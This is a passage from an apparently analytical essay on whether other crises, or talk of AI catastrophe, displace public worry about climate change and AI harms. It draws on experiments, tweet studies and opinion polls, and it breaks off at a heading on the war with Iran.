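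The caution seems right, because someone going through a bad month may report more worry about everything, whether or not one fear has spread to another. In the Norwegian panel, worry about infection was almost unrelated to the change in a person's climate worry. The team tested one other explanation, that people worried about both threats because they saw them as related, for example as two results of damage to nature, but it accounted for only part of the relationship.

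The evidence on attention also has gaps. China blocks Twitter, so tweets are a poor guide to what most people there were talking about. Attention to terrorism may have fallen partly because there was less terrorism to report while people were staying home. But these problems do not much affect the main contrast between attention and worry. If worry simply followed attention, climate worry should have fallen along with the tweets and news stories, but surveys did not find a decline.

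### Whether climate tweets became calmer

Smirnov and Hsieh concluded instead that the pandemic had displaced worry as well as attention. When cases and deaths rose, climate tweets contained less fear, anger and negative language in general. If people had been just as worried but had less time to tweet, we would expect the number of tweets to fall but their tone to stay the same.

A follow-up, *Finite pool of worry and emotions in climate change tweets during COVID-19* (2025), extended the data to nearly 24 million tweets from 2018 to 2022. Three standard tools for scoring emotion in text all showed that negative emotions became less common in climate tweets during COVID-19 surges. The effect was strongest in 2020 and weakened in each of the next two years. This is the best evidence from the pandemic for displaced worry, and the analysis controlled for news coverage, disasters and political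 events.

However, climate tweets can become calmer on average without the people who write them becoming less worried about the climate. For example, a frightened student and a calm energy analyst might both tweet about the climate in 2019. In March 2020 the student starts tweeting about the virus instead, while the analyst carries on because it is part of the job. The average climate tweet is then calmer because the student's tweets are no longer included. To rule this out, researchers would have to follow the same accounts through the pandemic.

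The subject of the tweets may also have changed. In the spring of 2020, lockdowns cut emissions and cleared the air over many cities, which gave people some good news to post. When Dunaief asked whether lower emissions could explain the fall in concern, Smirnov compared them to a crash diet, which does little for long-term health. That is a good reason not to be reassured by a few months of lower emissions, but people may have been anyway.

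Surveys are better evidence here because they ask people directly, including those who have stopped posting. However, Spisak and colleagues point out that respondents may say they are concerned because it sounds good, while hardly engaging with the subject in practice. If so, worry would look steadier in surveys than it is. But that would not explain why reported concern about the climate sometimes rose with the number of COVID-19 cases, unless the pandemic also made people keener to sound concerned.

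The tweet counts show that people talked less about climate change during the pandemic, but not that they were less concerned about it, as the headline of Stony Brook Medicine's press release claims (*Study Shows Pandemic Led to Less Public Concern About Climate Change*, 2022). Smirnov argues that the drop matters because politicians feel less pressure to act on a problem that people have stopped talking about, and this argument holds even if people are still privately worried.

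### The rise of AI in the news

AI became a major news story in the first half of 2023, when Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine was about a year old and many rich countries had their highest inflation in decades. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund, 2024) covers 5,846 articles that mentioned AI, published on 18 of the most visited English-language news sites in the six months before and after OpenAI launched ChatGPT on November 30, 2022. Coverage rose tenfold after the launch, and AI became more closely associated with danger.

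A war and an economic shock therefore did not keep AI out of the news. This does not refute displacement, because AI might have received even more coverage in a calmer year, and a subject that starts with little coverage can grow tenfold without needing much space. These data cannot show whether a new crisis would push AI out of the news once it was an established subject.

The figure may also be somewhat too high. Ryazanov and colleagues found the articles through Google, which may favor recent pages, though they doubted this made much difference. Google's search data also show a surge in interest in AI after the launch.

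None of this evidence measures how many stories were about catastrophe. Earlier studies that Ryazanov and colleagues review found that negative coverage of AI dealt with bias, discrimination and lost jobs as well as loss of control and war. Stories about a biased hiring tool and stories about human extinction both associate AI with harm.

Nerlich (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and existential risk*, searched the newspaper database Nexis on June 8, 2023, and found more than 2,000 English-language articles since 2005 that used the phrase "existential risk" and mentioned AI. About 200 of them were in British newspapers, the earliest from 2007. Interest picked up from around 2017 and rose sharply in 2023, when hundreds of executives and academics signed a statement on the risk of extinction from AI.

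The search phrase is only a rough guide because it excludes articles that say AI could "wipe out humanity" and includes ones that call AI an existential risk to publishers. A total over 18 years also can't show whether coverage fell during any particular crisis.

Nerlich's history contains one example of a crisis that may have drawn attention to AI risk. In April 2020, during the first wave of the pandemic, *The Guardian* wrote about *The Precipice*, a book by the philosopher Toby Ord on how humanity could end. Ord rated AI that does not share human goals as a greater danger than climate change. One article is weak evidence, but a pandemic is an obvious time to write about a book on catastrophes.

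The 2023 statement also placed AI "alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". Maratea calls this piggybacking, in which advocates attach their cause to a dramatic event that already has people's attention. If it works, a crisis could increase attention to AI catastrophe rather than displace it.

### How to tell whether a crisis displaces news about AI catastrophe

The counts by Ryazanov and colleagues and by Nerlich both end by June 2023, and neither sets AI against wars, elections or economic shocks. To do that, a researcher would have to separate the amount of news about AI from the part of it that is about catastrophe. Other AI stories compete for the same reporters and readers. Imagine a group of news sites that publishes 100,000 stories every month:

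| | Ordinary month | AI boom | AI boom and a new war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories about AI | 1,000 | 4,000 | 4,000 |
| Stories about AI catastrophe | 50 | 100 | 40 |
| Catastrophe as a share of AI stories | 5% | 2.5% | 1% |

In this made-up example, readers see twice as many stories about catastrophe during the boom as before, but those stories' share of AI news halves. The smaller share could look like displacement by stories about new products, company profits and lawsuits. When the war starts, the number of stories about catastrophe falls by more than half, but the total number of AI stories does not change because reporters write about AI in weapons. Anyone who tracked only the total would miss the drop.

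A crisis could increase coverage of AI while drawing attention away from the possibility that AI kills everyone. This is a realistic worry, given what Zhu and Sisco found about related problems. A recession would probably bring more stories about AI and jobs, and an election more stories about faked videos. A pandemic might be an exception, because some of the feared catastrophes involve people using AI to design a virus.

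The timing of events would also make displacement hard to measure. When Hamas attacked Israel on October 7, 2023, the British government had already arranged an international summit on AI safety for November 1 and 2. A simple comparison of the weeks before and after the attack could well show more news about AI catastrophe after the war began, even though the war did not cause the increase.

A fairer test would use unexpected crises and leave out weeks with a summit, a major new model or a prominent warning. Elections are less suitable because companies and campaigners know the dates and can plan their announcements around them. Tracking a few unrelated subjects would also help. If news coverage of AI catastrophe declined in the same weeks as coverage of asteroids and antibiotic resistance, a shortage of space would be a more likely explanation than a loss of interest in AI.

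Researchers could also use search data to compare places, as Kahn and Kotchen did in their study of unemployment. If a hurricane hit Florida, for example, they could check whether searches about AI and extinction fell more there than in other states. But few people in any one state search for such things in an ordinary week, so the numbers might be too small to show a fall.

Coverage of AI catastrophe may also fade without a crisis, as editors and readers grow used to the warnings. To show that a war displaced this coverage, researchers would therefore need to find that it fell faster after the war began than before. A recovery as news about the war declined would be further evidence.

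## Whether talk of AI catastrophe crowds out concern about present AI harms

Critics of the May 2023 statement on extinction risk objected that such warnings distracted people from harms AI was already causing. If they are right about ordinary people's worries, fear of what AI might do displaces fear of its present harms, even though both fears are about the same subject.

The best-known version of this argument is a June 2023 editorial in the journal *Nature*, headlined "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) summarize the editorial's two complaints in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*. One was that talk of doomsday encourages countries to race to build AI, which brings technology companies investment and weakens calls to regulate them. The other was that a small group of executives and technologists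 dominates the discussion of AI's risks.

Meredith Whittaker, a former Google researcher who is president of the Signal Foundation, had made a similar argument a month earlier. In the Fast Company interview *Researcher Meredith Whittaker says AI’s biggest risk isn’t ‘consciousness’*, she agreed that fear of superintelligent AI was distracting people from real threats, above all a handful of corporations' control of the technology. In June she told the Thomson Reuters Foundation that the technology industry risked having too much influence over AI regulation (Malay Mail, 2023).

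In Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, Alex Hanna of the Distributed AI Research Institute and the linguist Emily Bender called for attention to harms including wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography, wage theft by management software, and discrimination in housing and health care. They accused corporate laboratories of publishing reports that "misdirect regulatory attention to imaginary scenarios" and urged regulators and the public not to be misled. Bender has since told the BBC that companies were distracting people from environmental destruction and the exploitation of workers, according to Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026).

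### Four things that could run short

These critics use the word "distract" for several different effects:

| What could run short | The claim | What would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Public worry | People who fear an AI catastrophe worry less about bias, surveillance or lost jobs | Making people more worried about catastrophe lowers their worry about present harms |
| Press coverage | Stories about extinction replace stories about present harms | Present harms get less coverage than they would have had otherwise |
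| Money | Donors and governments pay for work on catastrophe instead of work on present harms | Groups that work on present harms lose funding |
| Lawmakers' time | Legislators and regulators deal with future AI and neglect today's | Bills on present harms stall while bills on catastrophe advance |

Of the four claims, only the one about public worry depends on the finite pool of worry hypothesis. The claims about money, lawmakers' time and space in the news could be true even if the hypothesis is false, because those resources are limited whether or not worry is.

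The claim critics make least often is that talk of AI catastrophe makes the public worry less about present harms. Swoboda and colleagues reconstructed the critics' broader argument that such talk distracts from those harms. The first premise is that talk of catastrophe has four effects: it increases hype and investment, lets executives who favor self-regulation dominate policy debates, helps companies steer public discussion toward future risks, and leads politicians to write bills about future AI. The second premise is that if it has these effects, it distracts from the harms AI causes today. This argument can hold even if nobody becomes less worried about anything.

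*The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, a Noema essay by AI researchers, argued that people and institutions have finite attention, and that people take cues from one another about where to direct it. It warned that a focus on extinction by AI could distract from climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. This is closer to the finite pool hypothesis than other versions of the crowding-out argument, but it is about attention rather than worry. The essay also conceded that talk of superintelligence might help by drawing public attention to AI safety, though it could backfire.

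### Three experiments with headlines

The best evidence on how talk of AI catastrophe affects individuals comes from Hoes and Gilardi (2025), *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. The two University of Zurich political scientists ran three online experiments with 10,800 people and no repeat participants: 3,000 Americans recruited in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

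In each experiment, Hoes and Gilardi randomly divided people into four groups. Three groups each saw five headlines with short opening texts. One group's headlines were about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, another's were about its present harms, and the third's were about its benefits. The control group saw no headlines. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that differences in style would not affect the results.

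People then rated statements about catastrophic risks, present harms and benefits. Study 1 asked how likely AI was to cause each problem or be capable of causing it, which Hoes and Gilardi call capability. They came to suspect that this question mixed up two things, so Study 2 asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant its impact would be if it happened. Study 3 asked all three questions. The catastrophe headlines had these effects, in points on each scale:

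| What people rated | Scale | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause catastrophe | 1 to 5 | +0.28* | – | +0.25* |
| The same | 1 to 10 | – | – | +0.31 |
| AI's capability to cause present harms | 1 to 5 | +0.18* | – | +0.12 |
| The same | 1 to 10 | – | – | +0.14 |
| Likelihood of present harms | 1 to 10 | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of present harms | 1 to 10 | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

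An asterisk marks an effect that stayed significant at the 5% level after a correction for the number of tests. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance, so without the correction, three or four would come out significant by chance even if the headlines had no effect.

The headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, as intended. If that had displaced concern about present harms, most estimates in the last four rows should be negative. Six of the seven are positive, though only the Study 1 estimate is significant after the correction.

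The exception is the perceived impact of present harms in Study 2, which fell by 0.42 points on a 10-point scale. After the correction its P value was 0.051, so close to the usual threshold that missing it is a weak reason to dismiss the fall. A better reason for doubt is that answers to the same question rose slightly in Study 3, whose estimate is precise enough to make a true fall of more than about 0.2 points unlikely. However, Study 2 included Britons and had each person rate only one statement of each kind, unlike Study 3, so the fall may have been real for some people or some harms.

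If the effect was real, a limit on worry may not have caused it. A biased hiring tool may look less important to someone who has just read five headlines about the end of humanity. In the same study, the catastrophe headlines tended to make people think present harms were more likely, which is hard to explain if the headlines had made them stop thinking about those harms.

### What the ratings measured

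These questions covered what AI could do, how likely it was and how much it would matter, but not how worried people were. As with the polls on climate change after 2008, the answers are a poor guide to worry, because a person can worry less about AI spreading misinformation while still believing that it does.

This also affects the other main finding, that present harms concern people more than catastrophe does. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Gilardi says that respondents were "much more worried about present risks". But the article reports that people rated present harms higher on capability and likelihood, and about the same on impact. Someone could be certain that AI will spread misinformation, put the chance of extinction at one in twenty, and still worry only about extinction.

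The timing also limits the experiments. People answered right after reading five headlines, so the results do not show what a year of such headlines would do. By February 2024, most participants had probably already seen news about extinction from AI. If that news had displaced some concern about present harms in 2023, the control group's ratings would already have been lower, and the experiments would have missed the drop because they measure only the effect of five more headlines.

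A further problem is that the control group saw no headlines. Critics of catastrophe talk object mainly that it replaces discussion of present harms. An editor who runs a story about extinction could have run one about wrongful arrests, so the fairest comparison is between people who read about catastrophe and people who read about present harms. Hoes and Gilardi plot the ratings of all the groups in Study 3, but their article gives no estimate of that difference. A comparison with no headlines may make the catastrophe headlines look less harmful than they are, because any alarming news about AI could remind people of its other dangers.

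The experiments could also detect some kinds of displacement much more easily than others. Suppose the ratings did measure worry, and that worry about catastrophe rose by 0.28 points at the equal expense of a dozen other worries. Each would fall by about 0.02 points, far too little for even these large samples to detect. A fall concentrated on other fears about AI, which the distraction argument predicts, would be much easier to detect. The results are therefore stronger evidence against the distraction argument than against the finite pool hypothesis.

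Hoes and Gilardi asked people to rate the importance of other societal issues. If catastrophe headlines lowered those ratings, this would support the fear in the Noema essay that extinction talk distracts from climate change and war. The article lists this question among its 19 measures but reports no result for it. It also lists questions that asked people to rank the risks, which would show whether present harms lost priority, but reports no results for those either. The data are public, so other researchers could check both.

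### Why one fear about AI might raise another

People who hear a new reason to fear something do not usually become less afraid of it for the old reasons, and they may start to suspect other problems too. For example, someone persuaded that companies cannot control their most advanced AI has more reason to doubt that they can keep bias out of a hiring tool. On this view, raising one worry about AI tends to raise the others.

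The 0.18-point rise in Study 1 fits this view, and the smaller rises in Study 3 fit it weakly. These rises do not show that fear itself spread, because people could have drawn a sensible conclusion about the technology without feeling anything.

If worry about one AI risk raises worry about others, displacement should be easier to find outside AI than within it. News about extinction from AI gives people no new reason to worry about the climate or the cost of housing, so no such increase would offset the effect of a limit on worry there. The missing result on other societal issues therefore matters more to the finite pool hypothesis than anything Hoes and Gilardi report about AI.

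A later survey, described in Travis M.'s *Study Report*, measured concern directly. In October 2025, Clearer Thinking, which publishes research on psychology and reasoning, asked 403 Americans to rate their concern about 16 possible problems with AI from 0 ("not at all concerned") to 4 ("extremely concerned"). Every pair of concerns correlated positively, with an average correlation of 0.48. So people who were more concerned about superintelligence, AI that outperforms humans at nearly everything, also tended to be more concerned about bias, job losses and plagiarism.

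As further evidence of a general level of concern about AI, Travis M. reports that a single statistical factor accounted for about half of the variation in the answers. This adds very little to the first finding, because when 16 ratings correlate at 0.48 on average, the largest factor has to account for about half of the variation. Hoes and Gilardi, using similar methods, found that catastrophic and present risks belonged to separate factors. The two results are compatible, because two kinds of concern can be distinct even if people with more of one tend to have more of the other, as with height and weight.

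The average correlation of 0.48 rules out a fixed total of worry that is the same size for everyone, which would have produced an average of about −0.07. Because the correlation compares different people, it cannot show whether a person's concern about bias falls when they start to fear superintelligence. The correlations do count against the idea that the public is divided into people who fear catastrophe and people who fear present harms, a division that describes activists and researchers much better than it describes everyone else.

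Misinformation ranked first among the concerns, followed by scams and authoritarian control. Job losses ranked fourth, bias tenth and superintelligence thirteenth, although the average for superintelligence was still above 2 ("somewhat concerned"). More than two years of warnings about extinction had not made it Americans' main fear about AI. Without a similar survey from before 2023, though, nobody can tell whether those warnings reduced concern about misinformation.

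The survey also included an experiment. About half of the participants read only a one-sentence definition of each problem, while the rest also read a longer description with examples. The description of superintelligence mentioned "the end of all life on earth". The longer texts raised average concern by only 0.14 points on the 5-point scale, which was not statistically significant. Travis M. suggests that people may already have settled views on AI, or may have been too concerned already for more information to make much difference. The second explanation implies a ceiling on worry, but the median person's average rating was 2.63 out of 4. Settled views therefore seem the more likely explanation, since concern still had considerable room to rise.

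### Coverage, money and lawmakers' time

*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the risks of treating AI as human, describes the distraction argument as still contested. It takes the headline experiments as evidence against a simple version of the argument about individuals, but leaves open how catastrophe talk affects funding, regulators' attention and institutions' agendas. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can make documented harms less visible.

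On institutions, Swoboda and colleagues rely partly on a 2023 analysis by Grunewald, who examined whether present harms lost attention after extinction became a prominent topic that spring. Grunewald found little sign of this in policy, Google searches or the funding of groups that work on AI ethics. Searches about AI ethics and related harms held steady or grew. Prominent critics such as Whittaker and Bender also gained Twitter followers faster than before, which is evidence against the idea that talk of extinction crowded them out.

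Funding for work on AI's present harms also appears to have grown. The Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $570,000 over five years in 2021 and $1.33 million over three years in August 2023. The Distributed AI Research Institute, where Hanna works, received $1 million over three years in 2021 and $1.1 million over two years in August 2023. In November 2023, ten American foundations announced more than $200 million for work on AI's present harms.

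Interest in AI of every kind soared after the launch of ChatGPT, which weakens all of this evidence. Present harms could have gained searches, followers and money while still receiving less than they would have without the talk of extinction. Foundations also take months to decide on grants, so those from August 2023 may reflect decisions that began before the warnings. The figures rule out a collapse in support for work on present harms, but not a smaller loss hidden by the boom. None of them counts news stories about present harms, so the claim about press coverage remains largely untested.

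Environmental politics offers only limited reassurance that concern about AI catastrophe won't crowd out concern about present harms. Rich countries did not neglect air pollution when climate change came to dominate environmental debate, and the share of their deaths caused by air pollution has fallen over the past three decades. But many of those countries had begun to clean up their air before climate change became prominent, and burning less coal helps with both problems. No single measure does as much to reduce both the risk of extinction from AI and bias in hiring tools, though independent audits of AI systems might help with each.

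Policymakers who hear a great deal about catastrophe can still act on present harms. Swoboda and colleagues point to President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which addressed bias, fraud, disinformation and job losses even though it came at the height of the debate about extinction. In 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom of California signed several bills on deepfakes and other present problems and vetoed one on catastrophic risk. But legislators had spent months on the vetoed bill, and a critic could fairly argue that this work distracted them from present harms.

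The British government's AI Safety Summit of November 2023 supports the critics better. Three of its four roundtables on risks dealt mainly with misuse of advanced AI, loss of control and similar dangers, and only one covered democracy, civil rights and fairness. Swoboda and colleagues reply that international meetings naturally deal with global problems, as climate summits deal with warming rather than local air pollution. This is a good reason for the choice, but a two-day summit can hold only a limited number of sessions, so the focus on catastrophe still left less room for present harms.

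Swoboda and colleagues also question whether catastrophe talk caused the effects that critics blame on it. Investment in generative AI rose nearly eightfold from 2022 to 2023, to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for that rise, and could also explain the growing fear of extinction. Executives have long dominated policy debates in other industries, and tobacco and energy companies did so by playing down the dangers of their products. A company that called its product a threat to humanity in the hope of avoiding regulation would be taking a considerable risk.

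They conclude that the distraction argument is largely unsupported, though they accept that some trade-offs probably exist. Their examples are sound but don't establish a general pattern, and most are American. One of the seven, Risto Uuk, works for the Future of Life Institute, which organized the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in AI development and so has a stake in the answer. However, Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist and well-known critic of AI hype, has also said that he was wrong about the distraction argument. He thinks groups concerned with AI ethics and with AI safety have often helped each other's causes in policy debates, despite their reluctance to work together.

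### How much attention catastrophe deserves

The philosopher Huw Price answered the *Nature* editorial on different grounds. He and the historian Matthew Connelly first replied within weeks, in *Nature and the Machines* (Price and Connelly, 2023). Price developed the argument in his own article, *Big bang, low bar* (Price, 2024), writing that the worse a possible disaster would be, the more improbable it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it.

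Price's main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986 after managers overruled engineers who had warned that cold weather could make its seals fail. NASA's managers said they aimed for a risk of one disaster in 100,000 flights, while its engineers put the actual risk at around 1 in 100. The explosion killed seven people, but an AI catastrophe could kill eight billion, so Price argues for a far stricter standard. Price suggests a crude upper limit of about 1 in 10 million, the risk of a serious accident on a commercial flight.

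On this reasoning, those who warn of catastrophe need only show that it is not wildly improbable, whereas those who want to set the subject aside need to be almost certain that it won't happen. Price thinks that *Nature* had nowhere near the expertise to be that certain, and that it was reckless to describe the concerns of leading AI scientists as "fearmongering". He also asks why people shouldn't care about both kinds of risk, given that decisions about today's AI may limit later choices.

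This is a strong reply to anyone who dismisses the risk of catastrophe, but it doesn't show that talking about that risk has no downside. Price accepts that time and money are finite. His principle sets the point below which people may ignore a risk, but not how much attention a risk above that point should get. A 1 in 10 million chance of killing eight billion people means 800 deaths on average. That is reason enough not to ignore it, but many present problems kill more people every week.

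Whether discussing AI catastrophe is a distraction therefore depends mainly on how likely the catastrophe is. Hoes and Gilardi cite a survey in which the median machine learning researcher gave a 5% chance that human-level AI would lead to outcomes such as extinction. If all of that 5% were extinction, the expected death toll would be 400 million, and few people would call discussing it a distraction even if it took some attention from biased hiring tools. Someone who puts the chance at zero, as Whittaker and Bender come close to doing, will consider any time spent on it wasted, whether or not it makes people worry less about present harms.

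## Whether other crises crowd out concern about AI catastrophe

If worry about AI works the way Weber thought worry about the climate did, a war or a recession should make people less concerned about AI catastrophe. Nobody appears to have tested this directly. But in the spring of 2026, when the United States was at war with Iran and the public was growing more pessimistic about the economy, a poll found 45% of Americans concerned that AI would end the human race, almost the same share as three years earlier.

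Concern might have been even higher without the war, so this is only weak evidence against displacement. The case for expecting concern to fall isn't strong either, because it comes from research on climate change and parts of it don't apply to AI.

### The argument from climate change

The argument runs as follows:

1. People can worry only so much.
2. Wars and economic shocks use up a large part of that capacity.
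3. AI catastrophe, like climate change, seems distant and abstract, so it loses out to nearer threats.
4. Therefore, when a war or an economic shock arrives, people worry less about AI catastrophe.

The first premise is most plausible if there is a limit to how much a person can worry. In that case, a crisis would displace worry about AI only in people who are already near that limit. *Climate Anxiety in Perspective* cites research in which climate worry fell during armed conflicts, but describes the evidence for the hypothesis as mixed.

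Whether the second premise holds depends on the crisis. People in a pandemic or a wave of layoffs have reason to fear for themselves. People may follow a distant war in the news for a month without being very frightened, in which case it takes up their attention but not much of their worry.

There is some good evidence for the third premise. YouGov (2026) found that 61% of Americans expected AI to affect society a lot, but only 19% expected it to affect their own lives a lot. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, argue that people are unmoved by warnings of extinction because they avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and cannot connect extinction with anything in their own lives. The Centre for Future Generations, a co-author's employer, reports that the team tested messages on 1,063 people. Messages about jobs and children had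 the most potential to mobilize people, and messages about existential risk did worst in every demographic group.

We would expect that of a threat that feels far away. But the test was about what might move people to act, and people can fear extinction without seeing anything useful to do about it.

Agar and Vilaça (2025) come closest to applying the finite pool of worry to AI in this way, but they argue the reverse. In *On Artificial Superintelligence and the Problem of Charismatic Extinction Threats*, they use Weber's hypothesis by name. They think that stories such as the *Terminator* films, in which a computer system turns on humanity, have made AI so gripping a threat that people risk worrying too much about it and too little about climate change. They offer no data, and they treat a sentence from Weber about limited attention as if it were about limited worry.

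Their account still poses a problem for the third premise, because in it climate change is the dull threat and AI is the vivid one. If they are right, worry about AI should decline less during a war than worry about climate change does.

Agar and Vilaça also distinguish between worrying less about AI because of new evidence about it and worrying less for a reason that has no bearing on how dangerous it is, such as a war in the Middle East. A poll shows only that concern rose or fell, so anyone who attributes a drop to a war has to rule out news about AI itself.

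They also point out that people can divide up the work of worrying. A cancer researcher may reasonably leave climate change to others. By the same reasoning, a war that distracted most of the public from AI would matter less if the people whose job is to prevent an AI catastrophe kept worrying about it.

### A newer worry

The best reason to think AI concern is easier to displace than climate concern is that it is newer. Evensen and colleagues suggested that people in Britain stayed worried about climate change during the pandemic because it had become an "intransigent concern" there. Few people had given much thought to AI catastrophe before 2023.

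Public opinion about AI catastrophe looks unsettled. In the spring of 2026, 18% of Americans told YouGov they were not sure how concerned they were about AI ending the human race. Android Central describes an October 2025 poll of 1,770 adults in which most Americans thought AI would destroy humanity one day, while 61% thought it at least somewhat likely that AI would never surpass human intelligence. At least a tenth of the sample must have held both views. The two are compatible, since AI could destroy humanity without surpassing human intelligence, but the overlap suggests that some respondents hadn't thought the matter through.

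However, unsettled opinions can move in either direction. A lightly held fear might disappear when a war starts, or just as easily double after one alarming story about AI. The newness of the worry is therefore a reason to expect large swings, but not a reason to expect that a crisis will reduce it.

### Why a recession might raise concern

AI also differs from climate change in how hard times can affect concern about it. In 2009, workers who feared for their jobs had a motive to doubt global warming, because measures against it might close their plants. AI itself may take jobs, so workers who fear unemployment have a reason to take the threat more seriously.

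Americans increasingly expect AI to reduce the number of jobs. McClain and Park (2026), in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, report that 71% think AI will lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64% in 2024. Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) recorded a larger rise in less time, from 56% in April 2025 to 70% in March 2026. YouGov (2026) found that most Americans already held this view in mid-February 2026, two weeks before the war began, so the war did not create the belief.

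Polls conflict on whether workers became more afraid for their own jobs as the economic outlook worsened. The share of American workers concerned about losing their job, hours or pay to AI was 35% in July 2023 and March 2024, 34% in August 2024 and 35% in June 2025 (YouGov, 2025). It was 36% in YouGov's spring 2026 poll, when the economic outlook was much worse. Quinnipiac University Poll found that the share of workers concerned that AI may make their job obsolete was 24% in May 2023, 21% in April 2025 and 30% in March 2026. The YouGov results suggest that economic gloom had no effect, while the Quinnipiac results are consistent with a considerable effect.

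A recession could make people more worried that AI will take their jobs and less worried that it will kill them. In that case, a poll on concern about AI in general might show a clear rise while fear of catastrophe was falling.

Fears for workers and fears of losing control of AI seem to go together politically. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that eight in ten Americans want the government to prioritize protecting workers and keeping AI under human control. Respondents did not have to choose between these aims, so the result shows that people can hold both concerns at once, but not that either concern causes the other.

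### Concern that AI will end the human race

Our World in Data points out that long-running, comparable data on what people think of AI are rare. The two YouGov series it tracks cover whether workers fear automation and whether people think robots will surpass human intelligence.

For catastrophe, the best available figures come from a question about how concerned people are that AI will cause the end of the human race on Earth. YouGov (2023) asked it in April 2023, and YouGov put it to another 1,989 American adults that November. Nanji, in *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?*, gives the result of a poll from the turn of December 2024, and YouGov published two more from 2025. The table compares the share who were very or somewhat concerned with two measures of economic trouble that Gallup and Gallup's *Most Important Problem* give for the same months:

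| Poll | Concerned that AI will end the human race | Say the economy is getting worse | Name an economic problem as the country's most important |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | 46% | 75% | 29% |
| November 2023 | 43% | 72% | 33% |
| December 2024 | 36% | 52% | 34% |
| March 2025 | 37% | 59% | 38% |
| June 2025 | 43% | 59% | 33% |
| April 2026 | 45% | 73% | 32% |

Concern about AI (first column) tended to be higher when more Americans thought the economy was getting worse (second column), with a correlation of 0.87. If economic trouble displaced worry about AI, we would expect a negative correlation. Concern about AI was lowest in December 2024, when the share of Americans who thought the economy was getting worse was at its lowest since June 2021.

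A defender of the hypothesis could instead cite the last column, where concern about AI tended to be lower when more people named an economic problem as the most important one (a correlation of −0.81). Someone who looked at only one of these measures could have confidently concluded in favor of either displacement or generalization, depending on the measure.

The economic outlook is the better measure of the two because people report it without ranking the economy against other issues. The last column can fall when people become upset about the government, even if they are as anxious about money as before. That seems to have happened in April 2023, when three-quarters of Americans thought the economy was getting worse but only 29% named it as the top problem. With only six polls, though, both correlations could easily be due to chance.

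Politics might also explain the pattern. Gallup's list of worries shows that people worry less about the country once their own party wins the White House, and the December 2024 poll came just after Donald Trump's victory. If some Republicans felt better about everything that month, their worries about AI and the economy would have fallen together without either affecting the other.

The simplest explanation of the fall from 46% to 36%, which doesn't require a new crisis, is that the warnings of 2023 had lost their novelty. The rise from 37% to 43% in three months of 2025 is harder to explain, but each poll had a margin of error of about four points, so sampling error could account for most of it.

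The polls aren't perfectly comparable either. The first two sampled American adults, while those from 2025 and 2026 sampled adult citizens. In April 2023 the question came third in a very short poll. In 2026 it was thirtieth in the published results, after questions about deepfakes, self-harm and whether to trust AI with deadly force. People who have just considered those topics may well be more likely to say they are concerned about extinction.

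### Pew Research Center's steady average

Responses to a question with a longer history have moved even less. Pew Research Center (2026) asks whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. The share who were more concerned was 37% in 2021 and 38% in 2022, rose to 52% in 2023, and stayed between 50% and 52% through 2026.

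The jump in worry about AI weakens the argument from climate change, because it came during the war in Ukraine and a period of inflation, neither of which had kept AI out of the news. In every month of 2023, Gallup found that at least 66% of Americans thought the economy was getting worse.

The flat line after 2023 may look like proof that nothing happened, but the averages conceal large changes in opposite directions. McClain and Park give these shares who were more concerned than excited:

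| Age | 2023 | 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 to 29 | 42% | 55% | +13 |
| 30 to 49 | 48% | 51% | +3 |
| 50 to 64 | 59% | 47% | −12 |
| 65 and over | 61% | 59% | −2 |
| All adults | 52% | 52% | 0 |

Concern fell enough among people aged 50 to 64 that something else may have displaced it. If the cost of living did, it should also have reduced concern among adults under 30, who face rent and grocery bills too. Their concern rose, and the share of them who expect AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 61% in 2024 to 73%. This fits the idea that fear about work adds to fear of AI. People in their fifties may instead have become used to the technology.

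Pew's question is also a poor measure of fear of catastrophe, because it is about daily life and compares concern with excitement. A person who was never very worried but has stopped finding chatbots exciting would move into the "more concerned" group.

### Why another poll found 73%

In September 2026, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that 73% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. YouGov's figure had been 45% six months earlier. Readers who saw only the headlines might conclude that fear of extinction had soared.

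Most of that gap probably comes from differences between the questions. It is much easier to agree that something "could potentially threaten" survival than that it "will cause the end of the human race". YouGov also let people answer "not sure", and 18% did, while only about 2% of Quinnipiac's sample gave no opinion. Leaving out the unsure raises YouGov's figure to 54%, which closes about a third of the gap.

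Some of the rest may be a real rise in concern, since Quinnipiac interviewed people after public warnings about rogue AI agents, which could well have worried them. But 52% of its respondents were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33% about AI agents acting on their own, so many of the 73% may have been thinking of terrorists or armies.

A question that Quinnipiac has repeated gives a better idea of the trend. The share of Americans who expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives rose from 44% in April 2025 to 55% in March 2026, the first month of the war with Iran. It changed little over the next six months and was 53% in September.

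### The war with Iran

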